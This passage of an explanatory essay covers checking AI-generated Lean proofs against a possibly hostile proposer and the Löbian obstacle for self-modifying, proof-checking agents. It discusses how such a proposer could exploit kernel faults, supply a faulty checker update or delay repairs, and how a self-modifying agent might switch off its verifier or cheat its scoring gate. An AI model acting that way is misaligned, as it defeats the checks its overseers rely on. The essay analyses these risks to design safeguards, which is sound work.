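A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean reads it. Users write their own tactics this way, but a hostile program can use the same access to tamper with the check or with the rest of the computer. Lean's manual therefore recommends different checks for honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, and malicious ones, which are written to mislead. It treats AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious.

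For honest work, the blue ticks and the list of axioms are usually enough. A tool called lean4checker goes further and runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, but it trusts the format of the stored files, which an attacker could forge. The manual calls Comparator the "gold standard". It works as follows:

1. Someone trusted writes the theorem statement in a separate file.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, so that any programs in it cannot reach the rest of the computer.
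3. It exports the finished proof as plain data.
4. Outside the sandbox, it checks the format of the data, runs the proof through the kernel and confirms that the theorem is the one in the trusted file.

The last step includes the same comparison with the target theorem that the agent's own verifier makes.

Comparator would have been safe from Hulin's fault even if it had never been repaired, because none of the submitted programs run alongside the kernel. But the kernel still has to read the exported proof, and a proof could trigger Kumar's fault as plain data, which a sandbox cannot prevent. Comparator's users also have to trust Lean's logic, the sandbox, Comparator itself and the person who wrote the theorem statement. When the manual was written, Comparator used only Lean's official kernel, with support for others planned.

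Running additional kernels adds little computing time. The Arena's largest valid test is Lean's main mathematical library. The official kernel checked it in about 34 minutes, Nanoda in 16 and the fastest checker in about one.

### More kernels or a simpler one?

Lawrence Paulson, who helped create Isabelle, responded to Kumar's disproof in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog, Machine Logic. He wrote that he was not gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and a monstrous new one might turn up the next day. But he thought there were lessons to learn, and in the title he asks why a prover's kernel has to handle so much.

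HOL Light's kernel has no built-in support for inductive types. When a user defines a tree, code outside the kernel constructs it from more basic mathematical objects and proves that it behaves as a tree should. A fault like the one Kumar found could not produce a false theorem in HOL Light, because only the kernel can create theorems.

Lean and Rocq put inductive types in the kernel partly because users want the kernel to run calculations. A Lean user can state that a function returns a certain value and have the kernel check this by evaluating the function. HOL Light has to break the same calculation into small logical steps, which is slower. Lean also stores its proofs, so an independent kernel can recheck them, as de Moura recommends. The organisation that develops Lean has promised to invest in more testing and more independent checkers, but it has not proposed simplifying the logic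 the checkers implement.

The five faults that could affect proofs from an untrusted source lend some support to both men. Four were in features that HOL Light's kernel does not have, such as inductive types and the machinery for comparing calculations. The fifth was an overflowing counter in the runtime, and even a very simple kernel needs a runtime. An up-to-date copy of Nanoda would also have stopped four of the five, including the counter fault, but it accepted the proof that treated a statement as data. A simple kernel and an independent one would protect against different faults, so builders should probably use both where they can. This comparison favours Paulson, though, because a list of Lean's faults cannot include any that HOL Light has and Lean lacks. A fair test would need equally determined attacks on Lean and HOL Light.

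Proving a kernel correct would in principle remove the need to guess how many faults remain. Carneiro's Lean4Lean, the partly verified checker written in Lean, can already check all of Lean's mathematical library and is only 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. But it had the fault that Kumar found, because its code for inductive types is a translation of the official kernel's, and the proofs of its correctness had evidently not covered that part. It is believed not to have the fault that Nanoda shared with the official kernel, though.

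A simpler logic also makes a checker easier to verify. Candle's developers verified their version of HOL Light down to machine code, and they were able to finish the proof partly because HOL Light's logic is small. Nobody has finished such a proof for Lean's logic. Builders who want a verified checker now therefore have a strong reason to state the target theorem in a simpler logic, even if the proofs get longer.

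### What this means for a suggester-verifier agent

Lean's developers repaired Kumar's fault within an hour of the report. That is fast enough for mathematicians, who can withdraw a false theorem, but an agent that drained the reservoir because of a false proof could not undo the draining. The builders could require a waiting period before any irreversible action and use the time to recheck the proof with updated checkers. This would protect the agent against faults that somebody else finds and reports in the meantime, but not against a fault that only the proposer knows about.

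An agent can tolerate a checker that rejects valid proofs better than a mathematician can. Lean4Lean wrongly rejected seven of the 150 valid proofs in the Lean Kernel Arena. Such rejections would be a nuisance for someone trying to finish a library, but an agent can use its fallback and lose only what the proposal would have gained over it. Its builders can therefore run several checkers and have the agent act only if all of them accept. They can also write every definition the target theorem needs in advance and reject any proof that adds an inductive type. This rule would reject some legitimate proofs, but it would have kept proofs from reaching the part of the kernel where Kumar found his fault.

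Builders also need to install repairs to the checker promptly, but each update replaces part of the trusted base. The proposer could install a faulty checker if it supplied the updates, or keep exploiting a fault it had found if it could delay them. Updates therefore have to come from people, through a channel the proposer cannot access.

Even with these precautions, the proposer might still fool the verifier, so it matters again whether the proposer is hostile. Suppose the builders think there is a 10% chance that it is, and a 13.6% chance that a hostile proposer could fool both their checkers, as in the table. If it succeeds, it floods the station, which is worth 0. Otherwise the agent waits, which is worth 0.50. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.136 × 0.50, or about 0.007. If the proposer is not hostile, it repairs the pump for a gain of 0.20, so the expected gain is 0.9 × 0.20, or 0.18. This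 is much larger than the expected loss, so the agent is well worth using.

Suppose the same agent runs a nuclear reactor. The fallback is worth 0.998, the best proposal is worth 0.999, and a meltdown is worth 0. The expected gain is 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.0009, while the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.136 × 0.998, or about 0.0136, which is 15 times as large. The builders could switch this agent on without any opinion about the proposer if the verifier were perfect, but with the checkers in this example they would do better to leave the reactor on its fallback unless they had strong independent evidence that the proposer was not hostile.

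## Why can the agent not simply approve a successor built like itself?

Suppose the proposer at the pumping station has written a better proposer and suggests installing it, leaving everything else unchanged, including the verifier, the theory T and the fallback policy. The builders would agree, because their argument by cases holds whichever proposer the agent has. But that argument relies on their belief that T is sound, and the agent needs a proof in T. Fallenstein and Soares tried to carry out the same argument inside T, but one step is missing. It requires T to prove something about itself that T can prove only if it is inconsistent.

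### What the agent has to prove

Let a be the action of installing the successor. The successor has a theory T′, a proposer σ′ and a fallback policy fallback′, any of which may be the same as the present agent's. When it observes o′, it takes an action successor(o′), which is either an accepted proposal or its fallback action. As usual, the target theorem is EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)), which follows if T can prove all of three conditions.

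The first condition breaks the utility of a into what may happen next:

EU(o, a) = P′(∗) · EU′(∗) + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, successor(o′))

P′(o′) is the probability that the next observation is o′, and EU′ is the expected utility from then on. The symbol ∗ covers cases where the agent no longer observes and acts normally, for example because a fire has destroyed its computer.

The second condition is that the new fallback policy is no worse than the old one:

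P′(∗) · EU′(∗) + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, fallback′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o))

The third is that the successor does at least as well as its own fallback, whatever it observes:

for every o′, EU′(o′, successor(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, fallback′(o′))

Suppose the present agent's fallback is worth 0.70 and the future looks like this:

| What happens next | Probability | Utility if the successor takes its default | Utility if it repairs a vibrating pump |
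|---|---|---|---|
| The computer fails | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The pump is quiet | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The pump vibrates | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Expected utility | | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The second condition holds because 0.71 is more than 0.70. If the third condition holds, each number in the last column is at least as large as the one to its left, so installing the successor is worth at least 0.71. The agent doesn't need to know that the successor will repair the pump to reach this conclusion.

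The first two conditions concern pumps, probabilities and whether the installation works. They may be hard to prove, but there is no special logical obstacle to proving them. The third concerns the choices of a program that may be cleverer than the present agent, so the agent can't work out those choices one by one and needs a general argument.

### The missing step

The general argument is the builders' argument by cases. The successor's source code takes a proposed action only after its verifier has accepted a proof, so T can prove the following:

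For every o′, either successor(o′) = fallback′(o′), or T′ proves "EU′(o′, successor(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, fallback′(o′))".

In the first case the two utilities are equal. In the second, the agent has shown that a proof of the inequality exists in T′, but it needs the inequality itself. To get from one to the other, T must prove the reflection schema for T′. For every formula φ(n), the schema has an instance:

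for every number n, if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n)

We can label the observations and actions with numbers, so φ can be the statement that a given action is at least as good as the default. The third condition then follows, and so does the target theorem.

*An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* gives the example of an AI called Deep Thought 1.0 that is designing Deep Thought 2.0. It seems enough for the first to know that the second has the same goals, acts only on what it deduces to be good, and makes reliable deductions, but it cannot establish the last of these. Weaver (2013) described the same difficulty in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, where the first agent has to affirm in advance that any judgement the second might make is correct.

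### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

□A stands for the statement "T proves A". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves □A → A for some sentence A, then T proves A. His theorem covers any theory, such as ZFC, whose axioms a program can list and which has enough arithmetic to prove basic facts about its own proofs.

*The Unprovability of Consistency*, a textbook chapter, introduces the proof with a mock argument for the existence of Santa Claus. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, Santa Claus exists". Assume that S is true. Then what S states holds, and since we assumed that S is true, Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if S is true, Santa Claus exists. This is what S states, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

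Ordinary mathematics blocks this argument because a theory like T cannot define truth for its own sentences. It can define provability, though, and Löb's proof puts "provable" where the joke has "true". It uses three facts about provability:

- If T proves A, then T proves □A, because T can check the proof.
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A gives a proof of B.
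- T proves □A → □□A, which is the first fact carried out inside T.

Now suppose that T proves □A → A. A standard construction, the diagonal lemma, gives a sentence S that T proves equivalent to "if T proves S, then A". T then proves each of these lines:

1. S ↔ (□S → A), by the choice of S.
2. □S → □(□S → A), from line 1 and the first two facts.
3. □S → (□□S → □A), from line 2 and the second fact.
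4. □S → □□S, by the third fact.
5. □S → □A, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □A → A, by assumption.
7. □S → A, from lines 5 and 6.
8. S, from lines 1 and 7.
9. □S, from line 8 and the first fact.
10. A, from lines 7 and 9.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where A is "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. If T proves this, then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1. A consistent theory of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency.

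According to the chapter, such a proof would not reassure anybody, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency. But the agent's builders already believe that T is sound, and they want the proof so that the agent can use that belief as a step in a proof about its successor.

### What follows if the successor uses the same theory

If the builders tried to give the agent this step by adding the reflection schema for T to T's own axioms, T would prove that every action is at least as good as the default. The diagonal lemma makes it possible to write axioms that refer to the theory they belong to. With the schema added, T would prove □φ → φ for each statement φ of the form "this action is at least as good as the default", and by Löb's theorem it would prove every such φ. The proposer could then submit a valid proof that flooding the station is at least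 as good as waiting, and a perfect verifier would accept it. By the same theorem, the schema's instance for 0 = 1 would make T inconsistent.

Adding only the instances the agent needs doesn't help. With two possible observations and four actions, the agent needs at most eight, but Löb's theorem applies to each one separately. If T includes the instance "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ itself.

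A commenter under *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* asks whether the agent could act whenever it can prove "if my theory is consistent, this action is good". This amounts to using a stronger theory, T plus the axiom that T is consistent. A successor built like this agent would also use the stronger theory, and to approve it the agent would need that theory's reflection schema, which Löb's theorem rules out in the same way.

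If the builders leave T as ZFC, the agent stays consistent, as far as anyone knows, but it cannot prove the third condition by this argument, so it rejects the better proposer and takes its default. This is the Löbian obstacle, which Fallenstein and Soares credit to a 2013 paper on tiling agents by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. The agent could still install a simple controller whose every action it can analyse directly, or use one of several partial workarounds.

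The obstacle also affects an agent that never changes its software, because its successor is the same agent at the next step. If the fallback is to hand the station over to a fixed controller, the agent has to show that remaining in charge is at least as good. It would normally do this by arguing that its later actions will be good enough, which again requires the reflection schema for T.

### A proof in hand and all the proofs to come

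The agent doesn't have this problem with a proof it has already received. The verifier checks the text and the agent acts, without having to prove anything about T's reliability. For any particular text t and formula F, T can even prove "if t is a proof of F, then F", which is a limited kind of reflection. If t is a proof of F, then T proves F and therefore the whole conditional. If it isn't, T can prove that by a mechanical check, and the conditional follows because its first half is false. *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic* (2014) calls this explicit reflection and shows that it is strictly weaker than the implicit kind, "if F has a proof, then F".

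The successor's proofs do not exist yet when the agent considers it, so the agent has to cover all of them at once. T proves the conditional for each text separately but does not prove that it holds for every text. Likewise, if T is consistent, T proves for each text that the text is not a proof of 0 = 1, but does not prove that no text is a proof of 0 = 1.

The gap between "each" and "all" arises because the axioms of arithmetic also hold in structures that add infinitely large "numbers" to the ordinary ones. In some of these structures, one such number satisfies the formal definition of a proof of 0 = 1. No successor could submit an infinitely long proof, but the axioms of T do not rule one out.

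A limit on the length of proofs would leave only finitely many texts, which T could in principle check one by one. But with 100 characters to choose from, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters, so the agent would need a shortcut. A reply in the same comment thread notes that Löb's theorem has a version for proofs of limited length, which has much the same consequences once the limit is large. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies a model of machine-learning systems that accept or reject their own updates. It finds that guarantees of reliability and progress cannot hold uniformly without limits, but that designers can recover them by restricting the system to bounded evaluation and finitely many proposals.

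Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that people have read too much into Gödel's second theorem. He describes a procedure that takes any proof in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and produces another PA proof showing that the first does not end in a contradiction. The procedure measures how complicated the formulas in the given proof are, takes a definition of truth that works up to that level, and shows that every line is true by this definition. Since 0 = 1 is not true by this definition, it can't be one of the lines. PA has such a definition for each level but none for all levels at once. PA also proves that the procedure always works, and Artemov counts this as a proof of PA's consistency within PA. He concludes that logic is no barrier to self-verifying AI.

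Artemov's result does not give the agent the step it is missing, whether or not it counts as a consistency proof. PA proves "for every text, PA proves that this text is not a proof of 0 = 1". Removing the inner "PA proves" would again require the reflection schema, and Artemov agrees that his method does not yield the single statement that no text is a proof of 0 = 1. The agent's verifier accepts only the target theorem, which is a single statement.

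The builders could loosen the verifier so that it also accepts a proof in T that T proves the target theorem. This would be safe if T is sound, and the agent could then approve a successor with the old, stricter verifier. But a successor built like this agent would have the looser verifier. The agent could prove only that T proves that T proves the successor's action is good enough, and the looser verifier allows only one "T proves" before the target theorem.

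### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares use a story about a button to show that the problem is probably more fundamental than an obscure feature of formal proofs. An agent wants the button to be pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step.

The agent reasons that if it does nothing now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will still get pressed later. It concludes that the button gets pressed either way, so it can safely do nothing now. It reasons the same way at every later step, so the button is never pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

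Each step relies on the next, and there is no last step. With a deadline, the agent at the final step would have nobody to leave the task to, so it would have to press the button. The argument also fails if delay makes pressing less valuable. Suppose pressing now is worth 1 and pressing one step later is worth 0.9. Then the agent can conclude only that doing nothing is worth at least 0.9, which doesn't show that doing nothing is as good as pressing now.

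In the formal version there is one observation, ô, and there are two actions, 1 for pressing and 0 for doing nothing. Write agent(ô) for the action the agent actually takes. The settings are:

- EU(ô, 1) = 1, because pressing achieves the goal.
- EU(ô, 0) = EU(ô, agent(ô)), because doing nothing leaves the same agent with the same choice.
- fallback(ô) = 1, so the default is to press.

If T proves its own reflection schema, the argument by cases is valid in T and shows that the agent does at least as well as its fallback, so EU(ô, agent(ô)) ≥ 1. The second setting then gives EU(ô, 0) ≥ 1, which is the target theorem for doing nothing. If the proposer submits this proof, the verifier accepts it and the agent does nothing, at this step and at every later one. The mistake does not contradict the definition of EU, because when agent(ô) is 0, the second setting becomes EU(ô, 0) = EU(ô, 0), which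 holds for any value.

If T is ZFC, the agent cannot use this proof, and if it has no other, it takes its default and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox". The argument that whoever acts next will act only on a proof is used both to hand over to a well-designed successor and to put off pressing the button. The reflection schema allows the argument in both cases, while ZFC rules it out entirely. Getting round the obstacle therefore requires a rule that permits the sensible handover without permitting endless delay.

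Several attempts have failed this test. According to *Vingean Reflection*, an agent using an early scheme called Marcello's Waterfall could put off its goal forever because it trusted itself. Fallenstein and Soares report almost the same failure in a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities instead of proofs. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* finds it again in agents that consult an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including those that use the device. The device has to answer that some agent will eventually press the button, but this answer is consistent even if no agent ever does.

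### How a Gödel machine rewrites itself

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003, ten years before anyone described the obstacle. In *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (2009), he explains that the machine's software starts with a problem solver and a proof searcher. The problem solver deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning program. The proof searcher looks for useful ways to rewrite the software, including the proof searcher itself. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, its initial software, what its designers know about the environment, and the rewards it should collect over its lifetime. These axioms let it prove theorems about its own future behaviour.

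The searcher tries short programs that write proofs. These programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule to earlier lines, so they cannot add an invalid line. An LCF-style kernel provides the same protection. One instruction turns the current contents of the machine's memory into a theorem, since running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output. Another stores a candidate program called switchprog, which would carry out the rewrite.

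An instruction called check() then looks at the last line of the proof. The target theorem states that

the utility of running switchprog at time t > the utility of continuing with the present software at time t.

If the last line has this form and t has not yet passed, the machine waits until t and hands control to switchprog, which may replace all of the software. Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version with ≥ instead of >.

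In this theorem, the alternative to the rewrite is to keep searching, and the utility of searching includes every rewrite the present software might find later. This is the basis of Schmidhuber's theorem that each rewrite is optimal in a certain sense. In the terms of the 2014 paper, a Gödel machine is a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to become another suggester-verifier agent with the same kind of fallback, and so on. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) keeps the name but replaces the formal proof with statistical evidence of improvement, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply to its design in this way.

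The original machine runs into the Löbian obstacle when it considers a rewrite that keeps its theory. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of making part of the proof searcher twice as fast. But finding proofs sooner helps only if the theorems are true. If the theory is inconsistent, the faster machine may just reach a disastrous rewrite sooner. The present machine cannot rule this out, because it cannot prove that its theory is consistent. It could still approve a change that leaves its behaviour the same, since the two utilities would be equal whether or not the theory is consistent. This would satisfy the relaxed target theorem but not the strict one.

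Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must pass up improvements it cannot prove, and adds that without a proof "humans cannot do much either". In this case, though, humans can approve the faster searcher because they believe the theory is sound. They could also add this belief to the machine as a new axiom, but the machine would then have a stronger theory whose consistency it could not prove.

### Why staying the same is so hard to beat

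A second difficulty is that a Gödel machine has to put an upper limit on the value of staying the same, even if the new program is simple and the machine knows exactly what that program will do.

Suppose a Gödel machine runs the pumping station, where repairing the pump is worth 0.70 and the best possible action, rebuilding the control system, is worth 0.90. No proof that rebuilding is a good idea is within reach, so we would expect the machine to repair the pump. To do so, it must prove that continuing with its present software is worth less than 0.70. But if its theory is inconsistent, its proof searcher might find a contradiction tomorrow. A contradiction implies everything, so the machine could then prove the target theorem for any action, and it might happen to choose rebuilding. Because the machine cannot rule out that continuing with its present software might be worth 0.90, it cannot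 prove that repairing the pump is better.

The difficulty here is that an inconsistent theory might license excellent actions, although people usually worry that it would license terrible ones. The relaxed target theorem hardly helps, because the machine would still have to find an action that is provably as good as the best one available.

Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the verifier will be unable to prove any action strictly better than the fallback. This seems too strong as a general claim, because waiting can lose reward that no later discovery recovers. In Schmidhuber's example, a machine could earn the maximum reward at every step by pressing a lever, but its initial problem solver first has to go through a long set-up phase that earns nothing. If the machine starts pressing now, it gets every remaining reward, whereas if it stays as it is, it misses at least the next one, even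 if it finds a contradiction immediately afterwards. A short proof can therefore show that switching is strictly better.

The exception is narrow, though. If waiting one more day means a loss of 0.01 for the pumping station whatever happens next, the machine can lower its upper limit on the value of staying the same from 0.90 to 0.89. Rebuilding would now pass if the machine could prove what rebuilding is worth, but repairing, at 0.70, is still far below that limit.

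## How can a proof-checking agent still change itself?

The Löbian obstacle blocks one argument, in which the agent proves in T that whatever T proves is true. The agent can still change itself if its builders require it to prove something else. Logicians and programmers have found several alternatives, which differ in how much of the agent can change and how much its builders must assume without proof.

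### Keep the verifier and change the rest

The simplest solution is to freeze the verifier. Fallenstein and Kumar, in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, imagine an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install new versions of itself. It installs a new version only if it has a proof that the version is safe until the next replacement. It also compares the code to make sure that the new version either keeps the same replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, or has none. The proof doesn't have to cover later versions, because the same mechanism will screen them. The designers still have to establish that the checker is sound and that its theorems are true, but only once.

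The pumping station's agent could work in the same way. Its target theorem is u(s, a) + F(s′) ≥ F(s), where F is the total expected utility of following the fallback policy from a given state to the end. If the agent installs a new proposer while carrying out its default action, the two sides are equal, because the fallback policy never uses the proposer. The agent can therefore prove the theorem without knowing anything about the new program. The comparison of code is still essential, because the fallback policy doesn't use the verifier either, so the theorem alone would also let the agent switch its verifier off.

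This version of the target theorem avoids the obstacle because it never mentions the agent's own later choices. The drawback is that an action is evaluated only by what the fallback policy would do afterwards. For example, ordering a spare seal today passes only if the fallback policy would make good use of the seal when it arrives. If the builders want the agent to rely on its own later decisions, they need the reflection schema again.

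The theorem also doesn't show whether a new proposer is better or worse than the old one. A program that always returns an error would pass, and the agent would then take its default action until somebody replaced the program. The builders therefore need another way to test whether a change is an improvement.

### A fixed gate in practice

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that can rewrite parts of itself if the changes pass a fixed gate. The agent can propose changes to its prompts, tools, skills and notes, and to the procedure it uses to propose changes. The fixed part of the agent holds the scoring programs, hidden test data, spending limits and the gate. Ganesan calls this part the kernel, although it does not check formal proofs.

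The gate rejects any change that alters even one byte of a kernel file. It then runs the changed agent on two sets of tasks. The new version may not score more than 0.03 below the present one on either set, or cost more than 1.5 times as much. If its score rises by more than 0.3, a person has to review it, because such a large jump may be a sign of cheating.

In six days in October 2026, the system produced four results beyond the published records in quantum information. All four came from the original version, so self-modification contributed nothing to them. The gate graded only one change that the system had derived from its own experience, a set of four lessons such as not repeating searches that earlier notes had covered. With these lessons, the agent's score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on one set of tasks and stayed at a perfect 1.000 on the other. But the agent cost 2.02 times as much,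 so the gate rejected the change.

Ganesan's own changes to the kernel mattered more. A fault in the kernel had kept the lessons of the first 16 runs out of the agent's memory. The agent could not repair it, because the fixed gate that keeps the agent from corrupting the kernel also keeps it from making repairs there. Ganesan also manually replaced the list of search strategies for mathematics, and the next session produced one of the four records.

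The gate can also fail if the scores it uses are wrong. In one run, the system chose to work on sorting 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, but it wrote the scoring scale backwards. A record-breaking 179 comparisons would have scored 0.364, below the 0.455 given to the existing record of 180. The automatic checks all missed this error, just as a flawless verifier would miss a reversed utility scale. The error did not cause the system to reject a discovery, because the search never found a valid network with 179 comparisons.

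### Replace the checker with one that proves nothing new

The theorem prover Milawa can replace its own proof checker. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, explain that it starts with a simple checker, here called A, which accepts only the most basic steps. Proofs made of such steps are enormous. A user can therefore write a new checker, B, that allows larger steps, and install it with a command called "switch". Before the switch, A must accept a proof of the "fidelity claim":

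For every text x and formula φ, if B accepts x as a proof of φ, then A accepts some text p as a proof of φ.

For example, B might allow the step from "P or Q" to "Q or P". Checker A has no such rule, but it can get there another way:

1. P or Q, which is given.
2. Not P, or P, which is a basic law of logic.
3. Q or P, by a rule called "cut", which leads from "P or Q" and "not P, or R" to "Q or R". Here R is P.

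To prove the fidelity claim, the user writes a program that expands each of B's new steps into steps for A, then proves that the expansion always works. Nobody has to run the program on a particular proof, because the longer proof only has to exist.

Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it restricts proofs of the reflection schema, which goes from "T proves φ" to φ itself. The fidelity claim goes from "B proves φ" only to "A proves φ", which is another statement about provability. If B is an exact copy of A, the fidelity claim is "if A proves φ, then A proves φ", which is trivial. But A can prove "if A proves φ, then φ" only when it can already prove φ.

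Milawa treats φ as a theorem once B accepts a proof of φ, but it never proves that this step is justified. Its designers built the step into the switch command. They can defend it with an argument made outside Milawa. If A's theorems are true, then the fidelity claim is true, so everything B accepts already has a proof in A.

This defence needs A to be sound, not just consistent. Adding the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" to ordinary arithmetic gives a theory that, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, is consistent if arithmetic is. But this theory proves that every formula has a proof, so it proves the fidelity claim for every checker, including one that accepts 0 = 1.

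Milawa repeats the switch until it reaches its eleventh checker, which accepts whole sequences of automatic proof methods as a single step. Kookamara, the website that distributes Milawa's documentation, describes this as using A to verify B, B to verify C, and so on. The first switch was the hardest to justify, because the proof could use only basic steps. It took 4,188 theorems and 1.7 GB of disk space. Davis and Myreen measured the benefit by writing the same moderately difficult proof for each checker:

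| Checker | Size of the proof (millions of memory cells) | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not finished, with over 25 GB of memory in use | – |
| 2 | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 5 | 1,049 | 52 minutes |
| 8 | 171 | 24 minutes |
| 11 | 27 | 2.7 minutes |

A suggester-verifier agent could use the same rule for its verifier. Everything it did later would still have a proof in T, even if nobody wrote that proof out, so the original guarantee would hold. No new target theorem would become provable, but some might become practical to prove for the first time, perhaps including the one for rebuilding the pumping station's control system.

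The fidelity claim does not ensure that the new verifier is useful. Davis and Myreen point out that a verifier that rejects everything would be perfectly safe to install. An agent with such a verifier could only use its fallback policy, so the builders should also require the new verifier to accept every proof that the old one accepts.

They would still have to trust the first checker and the code that performs the switch. The switch is subtle because the fidelity claim concerns a mathematical definition of B, while the computer runs a program. Milawa's kernel has to make sure that the two match. Davis and Myreen used another prover, HOL4, to verify the kernel's 1,700 lines and the machine code that runs them, except for a 200-line program that allocates memory. In a shorter paper, also titled *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Myreen and Davis report that the verification uncovered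 two minor bugs, neither of which seemed to allow a false theorem.

### Use a stronger theory to justify a weaker one

A theory cannot prove its own reflection schema, but a stronger theory may be able to prove a weaker theory's schema. Fallenstein and Kumar did this in HOL4, whose logic is higher-order logic (HOL). They reason in an outer copy of HOL about an inner copy, which is a formal description of the same logic. For almost any formula φ, their software proves in the outer logic that if the inner logic proves φ, then φ is true.

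The outer logic needs an extra assumption for this, which is that a set of "strongly inaccessible" size exists. Such a set is larger than the set of whole numbers, and so large that nobody can reach its size from smaller sets, either by collecting all the subsets of one of them or by joining together a smaller number of them. Set theorists have studied this assumption for a long time. The argument then has three steps:

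1. The large set provides a model, a mathematical structure in which every formula of the inner logic is either true or false.
2. Whatever the inner logic proves is true in every model, so it is true in this one.
3. The software works through φ piece by piece and proves that φ means the same in the model as it does outside. Therefore φ is true.

An agent whose theory includes the assumption can use this argument to approve a successor whose theory does not. But that successor cannot use the argument to approve another agent with the same theory as its own. If the first agent assumes ten such sets, each larger than the last, its successor can assume nine, the next one eight, and so on until the assumptions run out after ten generations. The agents' theories also get weaker with each generation, even though the purpose of self-modification is to improve.

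### Counting the updates that remain

Fallenstein and Kumar get round this with a technique called model polymorphism, in which the number of large sets is a variable. Let L(t) mean that there are t nested sets of strongly inaccessible size. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v of the system, together with every version it may lead to, behaves safely for t updates. The system installs v only if it receives a proof, in the inner logic, of

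for every t, if L(t), then Safe(t, v).

Now consider the present version, v₀. Suppose its designers have checked directly that it behaves safely until it replaces itself. Whatever version v it installs will come with a proof of the statement above. The reflection argument turns the existence of this proof into a fact about v, but uses up one more large set:

for every t, if L(t + 1), then Safe(t, v).

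Installing v also uses up one update. If every version that v₀ may install is safe for t updates, then v₀ is safe for t + 1. So the designers get

for every t, if L(t + 1), then Safe(t + 1, v₀).

The extra set and the extra update cancel out. This result, together with the direct check of v₀ for the case of no updates, is exactly what the system requires of each new version. Each successor can therefore meet the requirement by the same argument. To cover five updates, v₀ relies on five sets, the next version relies on four for the remaining four updates, and no version needs a weaker logic than the one before.

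To conclude that the system is safe for every t, the designers must believe L(t) for every t. L(t) holds for every t if there is a Mahlo cardinal, an even larger size that set theorists use. Assuming that such a cardinal exists lets the system change everything, including its checker. Fallenstein and Kumar note that Milawa requires a new checker to accept only statements that the old one could prove, whereas their approach could allow any checker that accepts only true statements, including one that uses a stronger logic.

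Model polymorphism suits rules that a system must never break, because any violation would occur after some finite number of updates. If the goal is instead that the button eventually gets pressed, an agent that has put off pressing it for t updates has not yet failed, however large t is. A proof of safety for every t therefore would not show that the button ever gets pressed.

The technique has not yet produced a working agent. Kumar tried to use it in Botworld, the simulated grid of robots. In his interview with Creighton (2019), *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, he called proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection a massive undertaking. His team built much of the necessary software and learned what a prototype would require.

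### Rely on a successor only for simple statements

The agent needs a weaker assumption if it relies on its successor's theory only for statements that some mechanical test succeeds for every whole number. If such a statement is false, the test fails for some number, and the steps of that failed test can be written out as a proof in the theory that it fails. A consistent theory therefore cannot also prove the statement, so the agent only has to prove that the successor's theory is consistent. For example, an agent that uses ZFC plus the axiom that ZFC is consistent could approve a successor that uses ZFC.

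The variant of the 2014 design that adds up utility over time steps can be made to fit this form. Its discount factors have a finite sum, so adding up enough time steps approximates the total to any desired accuracy. The claim "This action is at least as good as the default" then becomes infinitely many mechanical tests, one for each level of accuracy. This requires that the expected utility at each step be computable in principle and that the distant future count for very little. The successor's theory still lacks an axiom that the agent's theory has.

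### A gate above every gate

In the systems described so far, people decide once what a change must satisfy. Amin lets that standard change too. Her example of making (2 3 4) mean multiplication runs in a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. The user's program is at level 0, the interpreter that runs it is at level 1, the interpreter that runs level 1 is at level 2, and so on. The rule for applying a function to its arguments is ordinary data at level 1, so a program at level 0 can request a change to it.

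The program at level 0 submits the multiplication rule with a Lean proof that the rule is a "conservative extension", meaning that whatever worked before still gives the same result. The gate between levels 0 and 1 checks the proof and installs the rule at level 1.

The gate's standard is stored one level up, and a program can also propose changes to it, but only through the next gate up. No standard inside the tower is permanent. But Lean's kernel is outside the tower, and people still have to trust it and the definition of "the same result".

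Conservative extension resembles Milawa's fidelity claim, since both compare a new system with the old one without claiming that either is good. Conservative extension is therefore a natural standard for programming languages, but an agent meant to do better than its fallback needs to prove something about the results of its actions. Amin's open questions include the theory of repeated self-modification and which combinations of system and gate can never work.

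| Method | What can change | What the builders still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
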